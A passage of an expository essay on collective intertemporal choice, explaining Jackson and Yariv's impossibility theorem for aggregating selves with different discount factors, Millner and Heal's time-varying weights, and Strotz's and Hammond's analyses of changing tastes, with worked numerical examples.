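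Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with two extreme selves, one who cares only about the present (a discount factor of 0) and one who values all dates equally (a discount factor of 1). The adviser uses the average factor, 0.5, and utility equals consumption. Consumption is initially equal at three dates, and a proposed change adds 1 unit at the first, removes 6 at the second and adds 6 at the third. The first self gains 1 because it counts only the first date. The second self also gains 1, the sum of the three changes. The adviser, however, values the change at $1 - 3 + 1.5 = -0.5$.

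A similar change works for Constantine and Patience, if utility again equals consumption and the adviser uses their average factor of 0.65:

| | Discount factor | +42 now | −130 in the next period | +100 in the period after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 0.5 | +42 | −65 | +25 | +2 |
| Patience | 0.8 | +42 | −104 | +64 | +2 |
| Adviser | 0.65 | +42 | −84.5 | +42.25 | −0.25 |

Both selves want the change, but the adviser rejects it. An adviser who gave the selves' utilities equal weight would accept it, since the average of +2 and +2 is +2. Over these three dates, the two advisers differ only in the weight they put on the last one, which is 0.445 for the equal-weight adviser and 0.4225 for the other. This difference turns a gain of 2 into a loss.

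### Why there is always such a change

To someone with discount factor $d$, the change in the table is worth

$$42 - 130d + 100d^2 = 100(d - 0.65)^2 - 0.25.$$

This is a parabola with its lowest point at the adviser's own factor. It is negative only between 0.6 and 0.7, so anyone with a factor outside that interval gains from the change. Another self with a factor of 0.64 would lose, so the interval would have to be narrower. Raising the first amount from 42 to 42.245 narrows it by replacing the 0.25 in the formula with 0.005. The new self then gains 0.005, Constantine and Patience gain more than before, and the adviser still loses, but only 0.005.

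Jackson and Yariv's general recipe for an adviser with factor $\delta$ is to change consumption at the first three dates in the proportions

$$1-\gamma, \qquad -\frac{2}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\delta^2},$$

which is worth $(1 - \delta_i/\delta)^2 - \gamma$ to self $i$ and $-\gamma$ to the adviser. The square is positive for every self whose factor differs from $\delta$. With a finite number of selves, one can choose a positive $\gamma$ smaller than all the squares, and then everyone gains except the adviser. It makes no difference how many selves there are or on which side of the adviser they fall. Only a self with exactly the adviser's factor could object.

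Utility need not equal consumption. If the original stream is constant and the changes are small, each self's utility function is close to a straight line over the relevant range. The proof assumes smooth utility functions so that this approximation holds. The slope multiplies all three terms by the same positive number, so it does not affect whether the total is a gain or a loss, even if the selves have different utility functions. Suppose the selves and the adviser all have logarithmic utility and the person normally consumes 1,000 per period. The change in the table is then too large, and even Constantine and Patience lose by it. With a change one-tenth the size, $(+4.2, -13, +10)$, both gain and the adviser loses.

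In the table, each self gains 2 units from a rearrangement that takes 130 out of the middle period. The gain depends on the square of the distance between the selves' factors, so it shrinks quickly as the selves become more alike. If their factors were 0.64 and 0.66, a change of the same size could give each of them at most 0.01. Under the theorem, any violation of unanimity counts as a failure, however small. An adviser who used a compromise factor for two similar selves would violate unanimity, but the selves would lose little on choices of this kind.

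### The dictator's tastes and identity

The last step of the proof adds a third self with a discount factor of exactly 0.65. Suppose the adviser adopts this factor but has different tastes, and so a different utility function. The change $(+42.25, -130, +100)$ is worth nothing to anyone with that factor and 2.25 to both Constantine and Patience. Because the adviser's tastes differ from the third self's, there is some small exchange of consumption between two later dates that the third self likes and the adviser dislikes. If this exchange is added to the three-period change, all three selves favour the package, since Constantine and Patience still gain overall, but the adviser rejects it. The adviser must therefore copy the third self's tastes as well as its discount factor. Jackson and Yariv use five dates for this step, though they think three may be enough.

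With the third self present, using 0.65 no longer violates unanimity, because the third self objects to the change in the table that Constantine and Patience still want. The adviser's ranking of streams is unchanged, but under the theorem it is a compromise that violates unanimity when there are two selves and a dictatorship when there are three. The members of a committee can be counted, but it is much less clear whether a person has two motives or three, let alone whether one of them has a factor of exactly 0.65. The theorem is therefore harder to apply to a single person than to a household, even though its assumption of shared consumption fits the person better.

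The word "dictatorial" can also mislead because who the dictator is may depend on the selves' preferences. Pakhnin calls this ex post dictatorship, as opposed to the ex ante kind in voting theory. A rule that always follows the self with the median discount factor is dictatorial only in the ex post sense, since another self might become the median if that one became much more patient. So the theorem permits a rule that uses all the selves' preferences to choose which self to follow, but not one whose ranking combines the preferences of several selves with different discount factors.

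### When the selves can agree on a rule

The conflict disappears if all the selves have the same discount factor, however much their tastes differ. The adviser can average their utility functions and discount the average by the common factor. This rule respects unanimity, passes Jackson and Yariv's test and gives weight to every self. The conflict therefore comes from differences in patience. According to an early abstract of Jackson and Yariv's work, the theorem holds even when all the members have the same utility function.

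The impossibility also disappears if there are only two dates. Everyone wants more at each date, so the selves can disagree only about exchanging consumption at one date for consumption at the other. An exchange that adds $x_0$ now and $x_1$ in the next period, where one of these is negative, is worth $x_0 + \delta x_1$ to someone with discount factor $\delta$. This is a straight line in $\delta$, so if it is positive for selves with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, it is positive everywhere in between, and an adviser with a factor of 0.65 never overrules both selves. With a third date, the value can be a parabola that is positive at 0.5 and 0.8 but negative at 0.65.

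Single dated rewards are also harmless, even if the dates are far apart. Choosing 15 on a later date over 10 on an earlier one means a loss followed by a gain, so the sequence of changes switches sign only once. By Descartes's rule of signs, the value of such a sequence is zero at only one positive discount factor. If two selves agree about the choice, their factors lie on the same side of this threshold, and so does every factor between theirs. The change $(+42, -130, +100)$ switches sign twice, so it can have two thresholds, which here are 0.6 and 0.7. Jackson and Yariv give a more general condition, which is that consistent aggregation is possible when any two available streams differ only by a shift of consumption in one direction, either earlier or later.

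In slides from a 2012 talk, Jackson and Yariv suggest that this might help reconcile experiments in which people are consistent on simple tasks with evidence that they are inconsistent in more complicated decisions. A person could use a compromise factor for simple choices without going against any unanimous wish. But a person who adds up their motives' utilities with fixed weights can be inconsistent even about single rewards, as Constantine and Patience are when they choose between 10 and 15.

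The impossibility persists when the selves do not discount exponentially. In *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, Billot and Qu (2022) let each member's discounting follow any declining pattern. They do not require the group to be time consistent, only to value each date separately, using one utility function and one declining pattern. Unanimity still implies dictatorship if the members differ in discounting and no member's utility function is a combination of the others'. Suppose Constantine cares about food and Patience about music. A weighted sum of their utilities that gives food and music equal importance today gives music more importance at later dates, because Constantine discounts faster. No single utility function can describe a group whose relative interest in food and music changes with delay. The present-biased weighted sum that was available when the selves had the same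 tastes is therefore unavailable here.

### Separate consumption and differing beliefs

Stéphane Zuber studied the case in which members of a group, such as a household, each have their own consumption, and anyone can receive any stream regardless of what the others get. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group ranking can respect unanimity, ignore the past and be time consistent only if everyone's utility is additive and the group's is a weighted sum of theirs. For the ranking to be stationary too, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber's companion paper, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011), concludes that a society that insists on stationarity and unanimity must adopt discounted utilitarianism, the sum of everyone's utilities discounted at one shared rate.

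When people consume separately, an adviser who uses a single discount rate can violate the Pareto principle even with only two dates. Suppose utility equals consumption, and Patience lends Constantine 10 now and gets back 15 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.5, Constantine gains $10 - 7.5 = 2.5$. With a discount factor of 0.8, Patience gains $-10 + 12 = 2$. Both want the loan, but an adviser who weights them equally and discounts both at one rate is indifferent to it, because their gains and losses cancel at each date.

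Jackson and Yariv note that their theorem implies a version of Zuber's, but not the other way round. A ranking of all possible allocations includes a ranking of those in which everyone consumes the same thing, so if no acceptable ranking exists for the shared streams, none exists for the larger set. An impossibility proved using loans and other individual allocations might not hold when these are unavailable. Jackson and Yariv's theorem is therefore the relevant one for motives within one person, which can never lend to each other. Shared consumption also rules out an outcome that Pakhnin describes in the standard model of economic growth with separate consumption, where every efficient plan eventually drives the consumption of all but the most patient towards zero.

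If one multiplies a self's discounts by $1-\delta$, they add up to 1, like probabilities, so one can think of dates as possible states of the world. A similar impossibility holds for groups whose members have different probabilities and different tastes. Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that if such a group must maximise expected utility and respect unanimity, one person's tastes determine the group's tastes whenever nobody's probabilities are a mixture of other people's. Likewise, one person's probabilities determine the group's probabilities whenever nobody's tastes are a mixture of other people's.

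The analogy with Mongin's theorem is loose, because disagreement about patience causes an impossibility even among people with the same tastes, while disagreement about facts does not. People who share tastes but disagree about facts can average their probabilities, since an average of probability distributions is another probability distribution. Constantine and Patience cannot average their discounts in this way, because the average of two different exponential patterns is not exponential. Billot and Qu's result is closer to Mongin's, since it requires people to differ in taste as well as patience. Jackson and Yariv say that neither their theorem nor Mongin's can be translated into the other.

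Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, doubt that beliefs differ so sharply from discount factors in being open to error. They argue that one can never show a subjective probability to be wrong, and that the standard theory infers probabilities from a person's choices, much as it infers tastes. The difference affects how much deference unanimous beliefs and unanimous discount factors each deserve, but it doesn't change the mathematics.

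### Majority voting

The theorem applies only to rules that give each stream a number. Voting need not do so, and majority rule passes Jackson and Yariv's test of consistency. Adding a common first outcome or changing a shared stretch of dates does not alter any exponential discounter's preference between two streams, so it does not alter the votes. What majority rule loses is transitivity. Jackson and Yariv's example has three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Plan A gives them the same amount at each of three dates. Plan B changes these amounts by $(+1, -6, +6)$ and plan C by $(+2, -6, +3)$. With utility equal to consumption, the plans compare as follows:

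| Voter's discount factor | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

With three voters, B beats A with the votes of the least and most patient, C beats B with those of the two less patient, and A beats C with those of the two more patient. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever there are at least three voters with the same utility function and no majority shares a discount factor. Even the median voter's favourite plan can lose, because the patient and the impatient can unite behind a change to it that affects three periods. Pakhnin describes one remedy, which is to limit the vote to the voters' own favourite plans, in which case the median voter's wins. Majority rule is even less help to a person with just two motives, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree, so it settles nothing that unanimity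 doesn't.

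## Keeping plans consistent by letting the weights change

Constantine and Patience can both have a say and still keep every plan they make, provided their weights change from one period to the next. Jackson and Yariv's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a collective utility function that stays the same at every date. Millner and Heal reply that since the couple's combined ranking cannot be stationary, the couple must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Changing the weights gives up time invariance, while using the same weights every day preserves it but leads them to break some of their plans.

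In their footnote on the two senses of consistency, Jackson and Yariv mention the condition that the agent has no "dated utility functions". Millner and Heal object that the footnote doesn't make clear how much depends on this condition. Neither Constantine's nor Patience's utility function is dated, but the couple's can be. The introduction to Jackson and Yariv's 2011 draft omits the condition and concludes that groups without a dictator either need commitment devices or will reverse their decisions. This is true of groups that weigh their members the same way each time.

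### The only weights that work

Suppose self $i$ has weight $w_i$ today, and let $U_i(c)$ be that self's discounted utility from a stream $c$ that starts now. If the person receives $a$ today and $c$ starts tomorrow, the weighted sum is

$$\sum_i w_i u_i(a) + \sum_i w_i\delta_i\, U_i(c).$$

When two plans begin with the same $a$, the first part is the same for both, so today's choice between them depends only on $\sum_i (w_i\delta_i)\,U_i(c)$. Tomorrow $a$ is in the past, and new weights $w_i'$ rank the remaining streams by $\sum_i w_i' U_i(c)$. If the selves all have different discount factors, these two rankings agree about every pair of streams only when the new weights are proportional to $w_i\delta_i$. Rescaling them so that they add up to 1 gives

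$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\delta_i}{\sum_j w_j\delta_j}, \qquad\text{and after } \tau \text{ periods}\qquad w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\delta_j^{\tau}}.$$

Millner and Heal show that plans stay consistent if and only if, in each period, the planner multiplies each self's weight by that self's discount factor and then rescales the weights.

This is the same formula as for the shares $p_i(t)$, which explained why the couple seems more patient about distant rewards. Those shares measured how much each self counted, on the first day, in valuing a benefit $t$ periods away. Under the changing weights, each self has that same influence when the benefit arrives.

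The couple starts with equal weights and chooses between 10 now and 15 in the next period. The 10 is always worth 10.

| Periods since the start | Patience's weight | Value of the 15 | Choice | Choice if weights stay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 9.75 | Take 10 | Take 10 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 10.27 | Wait | Take 10 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 10.74 | Wait | Take 10 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 11.96 | Wait | Take 10 |

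On the first day, the couple planned to wait for the 15 if the choice came one period later. With the new weights they keep that plan, which they broke with equal weights. But their choices are no longer time-invariant. Offered 10 now or 15 in the next period, they take the 10 on the first day and wait for the 15 on every later day.

The couple's preferences always respect unanimity. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so the couple prefers any stream that both people prefer. The change $(+42, -130, +100)$, which the adviser with a compromise factor rejected, is worth 2 to each person, so it is worth 2 to the couple under any such weights. Neither weight ever reaches zero, so neither person becomes a dictator.

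*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016), an earlier version of the argument, lets the weights depend only on the date. The published version lets them depend on everything the group has consumed so far, but the result is the same, because the formula for the weights contains only the starting weights, the discount factors and the number of periods. So a couple who rank streams by a weighted sum can't be sure of keeping their plans if they give extra weight to whichever of them has recently had less influence.

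### The patient self takes over

Each period, the ratio of Patience's weight to Constantine's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Giving Constantine more weight at the start only delays the point at which Patience has most of it. If Constantine began with 99 per cent, Patience would still have more than half by the tenth period. The weights shift more slowly when the selves' discount factors are closer. With yearly factors of 0.95 and 0.97, the ratio doubles about every 33 years, and a patient self that started with half the weight would have about 70 per cent after forty years.

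On the first day, Constantine has little reason to object, because Constantine values a benefit ten periods away at about a thousandth of its immediate value, while Patience values it at about a tenth. It makes sense for Constantine to have more influence over the near future and Patience over the distant future. But when the tenth period arrives, Constantine cares about it as much as Patience does and has almost no influence over it.

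The outcome is harsher if people consume separately, as in the growth model that Pakhnin surveys. Even if the differences in patience are tiny, the less patient members end up with almost nothing because they borrow against their wealth to consume more at first and later have to repay. If Constantine and Patience had logarithmic utility and divided a total each period, each person's share would equal their weight. Constantine would get half at first and less than 1 per cent in the tenth period. Pakhnin takes such results as a reason to doubt the usual notion of efficiency when people differ in patience. In a version of the model where nobody can borrow, the less patient members keep living on their wages, but the outcome is no longer efficient.

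An impatient motive within one person loses only its influence, since it still enjoys whatever the person consumes.

The changing weights can also arise without anyone imposing them. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2018) models a group that pools its capital and decides each period how much to save and how to divide the rest. To be efficient as judged in the first period, the group must divide consumption in period $t$ as if member $i$ had a weight proportional to $w_i(0)\delta_i^t$. These are Millner and Heal's weights. The group's preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but they are time-consistent.

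Alcalá argues that Jackson and Yariv's group breaks its plans because it lacks "key instruments to resolve intertemporal conflicts". The group's weights are constant, and all its members consume the same given stream. A single person can use only part of Alcalá's solution, because they can change the weights on their motives but cannot divide consumption between them.

### The first day governs all the others

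Suppose two advisers use the changing weights and start by weighting Constantine and Patience equally, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On Tuesday the first adviser gives Patience a weight of 0.615 and waits for the 15, while the second gives her 0.5 and takes the 10. Both advisers are time-consistent and respect unanimity. Their weights will never coincide, although both will come ever closer to following Patience.

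Millner and Heal acknowledge that these preferences behave as if time had a fixed starting point. The selves' own preferences don't provide one, because Constantine and Patience each judge the future the same way every day. The choice of starting date can matter a lot. An adviser who started ten periods before Monday would have had to give Constantine about 99 per cent of the weight at the start for the two selves to have equal weights on Monday.

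The choice of starting date and starting weights determines how much each self counts from then on. The adviser may recalculate the weighted sum every morning, but the result always agrees with the first day's ranking. Even if an unforeseen option appears, the adviser ranks it as the first day's weights would have ranked it. Re-aggregating therefore gives the same result as writing down the first day's ranking and obeying it.

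Plans can also be kept without giving one day this control. Pakhnin describes a sophisticated planner, who uses the same weights every day but foresees being tempted to change course. This planner chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow. The daily rankings still conflict, but the planner has allowed for this in choosing the plan. In a model with separate consumption, Drugeon and Wigniolle (2016) found that if the members have equal weights and the same utility function, such a planner gives everyone the same amount at each date. The impatient members therefore keep their share, but the group misses some mutually beneficial exchanges, such as a loan from Patience to Constantine.

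### Ada, Bertha and the past

Millner and Heal's main argument for consistency over invariance is a story about twins. Ada and Bertha are single, childless and equally wealthy. On their sixtieth birthday they inherit a fortune from a distant cousin who left no will. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner who wants to treat them equally gives each of them half. If the planner is time-consistent, the division is final, and the twins can spend their money as they please.

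A time-invariant planner who comes back ten years later finds that Ada has spent much more than Bertha. The planner reasons that the past cannot be changed and that the twins are otherwise in the same position as before, so it takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada to make their holdings equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to think this is unfair to Bertha and Ada should take responsibility for her spending.

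That reaction seems right, but it may have little to do with the changing weights. Bertha saved on the understanding that the money was hers, and she would have little reason to save if the planner kept redividing it. The weights also don't depend on how extravagant Ada has been. Suppose a thief had taken Ada's half on the first day, so that she never had her wild decade. With yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97, her weight at seventy would still be about 45 per cent, the same as if she had spent the money. Giving her less weight is much harder to justify when the money was stolen.

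Millner and Heal suggest that the past might matter because people's welfare includes what they have already enjoyed, perhaps through memory. They define a self's lifetime utility at date $\tau$ as

$$\sum_{t<\tau}\delta_i^t u(c_t) \;+\; \delta_i^{\tau}\left[u(c_\tau) + \delta_i u(c_{\tau+1}) + \delta_i^2 u(c_{\tau+2}) + \dots\right].$$

The first part has already happened, so only the second can affect a choice. A constant weight $w_i$ on lifetime utility therefore has the same effect as a weight of $w_i\delta_i^{\tau}$, the changing weight before rescaling, on the utility still to come. On this reading, the planner keeps each twin's weight constant and judges their lives as a whole from the inheritance onwards.

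No choice that Ada or Bertha makes for herself could show which reading is correct, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number does not change her preferences.

The lifetime reading makes the rule sound fairer than it is. Ada gets less in the tenth period because the formula multiplies her enjoyment by $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, and Bertha's by $0.97^{10}$, or about 0.74. She does not get less because she has already had more, since her past adds a fixed amount to her lifetime utility and drops out of every comparison the planner makes. For Constantine, a pleasure in the tenth period adds only a thousandth of what the same pleasure would have added on the first day. Memory is a poor justification for this, since memories usually fade and the formula counts the oldest pleasures most.

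They also suggest that some dates matter morally even if people care only about the future. This fits the twins better. The inheritance gave them both a claim at the same moment, so it is natural to judge the division from that date.

### A nation with oil

Millner and Heal think time invariance is more plausible when the decision-makers change over time. They imagine a nation that discovers enough oil to provide income for generations and invests the proceeds in public goods that benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens, the Avaricious, favour a high discount rate between generations, and others, the Benevolent, favour a low one. The citizens alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

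Adding up the lifetime utilities of everyone who will ever live would produce a time-consistent plan, but the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much future generations matter. Millner and Heal think it more likely that each generation will compromise between the opinions of its own members. If the mix of opinions stays the same, the weights will too, and each generation will be inclined to revise the plan it inherits. The earlier generations that might object will no longer be alive.

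This is a prediction about how nations behave, and Millner and Heal say that it does not show that a society ought to be time-invariant. The twins' story is about what would be fair, so the two examples do not support the two properties equally.

### Which case a single life resembles

If a person's motives persist, they form a fixed group like the twins, and each will still be there when the later steps of a plan come due. But they share one stream, as the citizens share their public goods. Consistency was easy for the twins because the planner could give each of them half the money and leave. One bank balance can't be divided between two motives in this way. If the person spends the money today, the spending serves both motives and leaves neither with savings, so neither has separate money that needs protecting, as frugal Bertha did.

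The remaining argument for consistency depends on the starting date, and a life has an obvious one only for some purposes. Someone who opens a pension at thirty could reasonably judge later withdrawals by the weights they chose then. The choice between work and rest has no such date. One could count from the start of adulthood, but then the person would be bound for life by the weights they had at twenty. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.8 per day, Patience would have 99 per cent of the weight within a fortnight.

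The oil nation is the better comparison if the person at each date is a separate self with its own right to decide. Each day's self would then weigh the same motives afresh, just as each generation weighs the same opinions. This may well describe how people behave when they reconsider their plans each day. But it doesn't settle whether today's self has the right to overrule yesterday's, and letting the weights change assumes without argument that it does not.

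### The same formula as Bayes's rule

The changing weights have a much clearer justification when they represent beliefs. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all. If the risk is known and the same in every period, the blackbird should discount the raspberries exponentially. In Peter Sozou's 1998 model, the risk is constant but unknown, like the yearly risk of death in the earlier example.

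Suppose there are two possibilities, with probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$, and that under possibility $i$ the berries survive each period with probability $\delta_i$. Their expected value at delay $t$ is then proportional to $w_1\delta_1^t + w_2\delta_2^t$, exactly as for a couple with those weights and discount factors. After a period without crows, Bayes's rule says to multiply the probability of each possibility by the chance it gave to what happened, and then rescale. That chance is $\delta_i$, so the new probability is

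$$\frac{w_i\delta_i}{\sum_j w_j\delta_j},$$

which is Millner and Heal's formula. If survival chances of 0.5 and 0.8 were equally likely at first, the probability of the higher one is 0.615 after one period without crows and about 0.99 after ten.

Sozou's model can explain why someone is more patient about distant rewards, but Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it cannot explain why people break their plans. In an example they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, most people in February would rather do seven hours of tax work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they are tempted to put it off. In Sozou's model, they would put it off because the work might become unnecessary, for instance if Congress repealed the tax. The longer this fails to happen, the less likely it seems, so they should become more determined to do the work on 1 April.

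People facing an unknown risk and couples whose weights change therefore both become more patient over time, and both keep their plans. But someone who survived ten periods and then went back to even odds would be ignoring evidence, while Constantine and Patience could go back to equal weights without ignoring any. Someone unsure which of their own motives to trust also learns nothing by waiting, unless the passage of time is itself evidence that the patient motive was right.

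This also affects advisers who start at different dates. Suppose two advisers disagree about an unknown risk because one has watched for longer. If they began with the same probabilities, they can share what they have seen and reach the same answer. But Monday's and Tuesday's advisers can tell each other everything they know about Constantine and Patience and still disagree about whether to take the 10.

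## Successive selves and Hammond's account of changing tastes

An adviser who gives Constantine and Patience equal weight every day will sometimes want to overturn the previous day's plan. Economists had studied this problem for decades before Jackson and Yariv's theorem, but in a single person whose preferences change over time. Strotz (1956) asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether someone who picks the best plan today will follow it later, if they are free to reconsider and nothing has surprised them. In general they will not, if they discount a benefit according to how far away it is. For example, someone who wants champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday can want it equally all year. But if they care more about whatever is close, they will want it more as the day approaches, and may spend money on it that they had set aside for October.

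Strotz described three responses. A naive person, whom Strotz calls a "spendthrift", doesn't notice the problem and follows today's best plan until tomorrow's best plan replaces it. A sophisticated person, like the planner in Pakhnin's survey, considers only plans they will carry out, and so treats their own later behaviour as a constraint, like a budget. Other people bind themselves in advance by removing the later options or penalizing them. Strotz's examples include joining the army and paying into Christmas savings clubs that offer poor interest. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will often pay to keep their options open.

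### The potential addict

Peter Hammond's standard example, from 1976, is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through it as a decision tree:

```
first decision --+-- take the drug -- second decision --+-- stop in time  (a)
                 |                                      |
                 |                                      +-- carry on      (b)
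                 |
                 +-- never take it                                        (c)
```

At the first decision, the person prefers enjoying the drug and stopping in time (a) to never taking it (c), and prefers never taking it to addiction (b). Once they have taken the drug, they prefer carrying on (b) to stopping (a).

The naive person takes the drug in order to reach a, but their preferences have changed by the second decision, so they keep taking it and end up with the outcome they originally ranked last. The sophisticated person foresees that they would not stop, so a is not available to them. They choose between b and c, and never take the drug. A person who can bind themselves does better than either. If they can arrange for a friend to confiscate the drug after a week, they can take it and still reach a.

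Lotito adds another response, resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen later formalised. The resolute person also reaches a, but without the friend. They decide to stop in time and then stop, even though by then they would rather carry on. This is hard for an addict, because addiction in the example simply means preferring to carry on.

*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) points out that a person's actions cannot reveal a plan the person never carried out. Someone who saw only the naive addict's actions could easily conclude that he had wanted to be an addict from the start, because a person who did want that would behave the same way.

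### What Hammond proved

Hammond's theorem is about coherence, which requires that a person's choices correspond to a single preference relation. According to Hammond's summary of the 1976 paper on the University of Warwick's page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, naive and sophisticated choice are, under some special assumptions, both coherent when they lead to the same decisions and both incoherent when they don't. They lead to the same decisions when tastes are "essentially consistent".

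The addict's tree shows how both can fail. When offered only two outcomes at a time, the person chooses b over a if they have already taken the drug, c over b if stopping is impossible, and a over c if carrying on is impossible. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three outcomes can produce them. The naive and the sophisticated person make the same three choices, since foresight only makes a difference when all three outcomes are on offer. The sophisticated person is therefore incoherent, even though they keep every plan they make.

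A reversal of preference need not do harm. Suppose the person originally ranked the outcomes a, b, c, because even addiction seemed better than never trying the drug. The naive person still ends up at b, and so does the sophisticated one, who sees that the real choice is between b and c. If c came first in the original ranking, neither would take the drug. In this tree, they choose differently only when c is originally ranked between a and b, the two outcomes whose order later reverses.

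Hammond takes a person's changing preferences as given and asks which ways of choosing make sense of them. He doesn't combine the preferences of several selves or use the Pareto principle, which would require respecting their unanimous wishes. In a companion paper of 1977, he comes closer to group decisions by asking when the choice of one policy for all time can be extended to consistent choices in problems where people may change policy later. For an individual, this is always possible if and only if the choices follow an ordering. For a society whose choices depend on those of its members, the condition is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which doesn't involve unanimity and requires the social choice from a set of options to depend only on people's views of those options.

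### The couple as a potential addict

Hammond's analysis bears on Jackson and Yariv's theorem because a planner who re-aggregates with fixed weights behaves like a person with changing tastes. Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and equal weights, can end up in the addict's position. Suppose they can have 6.6 units of utility today. If they decline, they can choose in the next period between 10 units then and 15 units one period later. Summed across the two of them, the 15 is worth 13.35 today, the 6.6 is worth 13.2 and the 10 is worth 13. In the next period, as before, they prefer the 10 to the 15.

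A naive adviser turns down the 6.6, planning to get the 15, but then takes the 10. A sophisticated adviser takes the 6.6. An adviser who can bind the couple gets them the 15, as does one who lets the weights change by Millner and Heal's rule. Neither Constantine's nor Patience's preferences have changed, so the change in tastes occurs only in their weighted sum.

Foresight sometimes makes no difference even though the couple keep revising their plans. Suppose they have £2,095 to spend over three periods, earn no interest, and get logarithmic utility from money. The equally weighted sum of their utilities has weights of 1, 0.65 and 0.445 on the three dates, so the best plan is to spend £1,000, £650 and £445. In the second period they add up their utilities again and divide the remaining £1,095 in the ratio 1 to 0.65, spending about £664 and £431. A sophisticated couple foresee this division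 but still spend £1,000 at first, because with logarithmic utility the way their later selves divide the remainder does not affect how much is worth leaving.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, credit Robert Pollak with discovering this agreement in 1968. They call such spending effectively consistent because a person with one unchanging utility function would spend the money in the same way. The agreement holds for dividing a budget at given prices. The same couple is as incoherent as the addict when choosing between the 6.6, the 10 and the 15, so the case is not a counterexample to Hammond, even though naive and sophisticated choice coincide in it while tastes change.

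Sophisticated planning achieves effective consistency and weights both motives equally every day, but the resulting spending violates the Pareto principle. Moving £20 out of the £664 and adding £10 to each of the other two amounts would raise Constantine's utility by about 0.0004 units and Patience's by about 0.0001, so both want the change. The violation arises even though each day's ranking respects unanimity, because the couple cannot make the change last without binding themselves. They would approve it on the first day, but in the next period they would redivide whatever was left.

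### Whether a consistent plan exists

Strotz's advice to choose the best plan among those one will follow works only if there is a best one. Suppose today's self decides how much money to leave for tomorrow and wants tomorrow's self to save all of it. Tomorrow's self will save any amount below £60 but will spend £60 or more on a weekend away. Leaving £59 is better than leaving £58, £59.90 is better still, and no amount below £60 is the best. If money comes in whole pennies, the best amount to leave is £59.99.

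Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari gave an example of this kind of failure in 1973. Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005) builds on it to show that Strotz's model may not be well defined when a person has infinitely many options. One could try to repair the £60 example by assuming that tomorrow's self is indifferent at exactly £60 and does what today's self would like. This may not work with several earlier selves, because they can disagree about how the later self should break the tie. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the difficulty is widespread. If consumption can take any value in a range and, after every history, the person would like to bind themselves on some small matter, the quasi-hyperbolic model cannot accommodate that person over more than three periods.

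Peleg and Yaari treated the self at each date as a separate player in a game. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. This means looking for a stable plan instead of the best one, and a game can have several stable plans.

Another remedy is to change the model's psychological assumptions. In Strotz's model, tomorrow's self has no self-control and switches abruptly from saving everything to spending everything. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) note that even a little self-control smooths out such jumps and makes long-run behaviour well defined. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of self-control can approximate Strotz's so closely that no finite set of observed choices could distinguish the two. The failure is therefore a serious mathematical problem, but it is little evidence about whether real people, who cannot divide money more finely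 than a penny, can plan sensibly.

### Who votes when the voters are selves at different dates

So far the conflict has come from changing preferences, but Strotz saw that it can also come from a change in who decides. He described an individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared these individuals to a family of brothers, each of whom cares about himself and, to varying degrees, about the others. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from an estate, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. The current head may therefore want to set up an irrevocable trust, or to give his favourite brothers much larger shares while he still can.

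The same thing can happen among selves with identical patience. Suppose a person lives for three dates, and the self at each date has a discount factor of 0.5 and cares only about its present and future. If all three selves have equal weight, the sum of their utilities values the dates as follows:

| | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Self 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
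| Self 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three selves | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Selves 1 and 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Later dates count for more because more selves care about them. Now let the person choose between 12 units of utility at date 1 and 10 at date 2. Whether they stick to their choice depends on who has a vote:

| Who votes | Decision at date 0 | Decision at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The current self only | Take the 12 (6 against 2.5) | Take the 12 (12 against 5) |
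| The current self and all later selves | Take the 12 (18 against 17.5) | Wait for the 10 (12 against 15) |
| All selves, past ones included | Take the 12 (18 against 17.5) | Take the 12 (18 against 17.5) |

The plan changes in the middle row only because self 0 has lost its vote. All the selves have the same discount factor, so this inconsistency has a different source from the one in Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The change is also the opposite of temptation, since three impatient selves end up waiting for a smaller reward. This happens because self 2 does not care about date 1 and has more influence once self 0 is gone.

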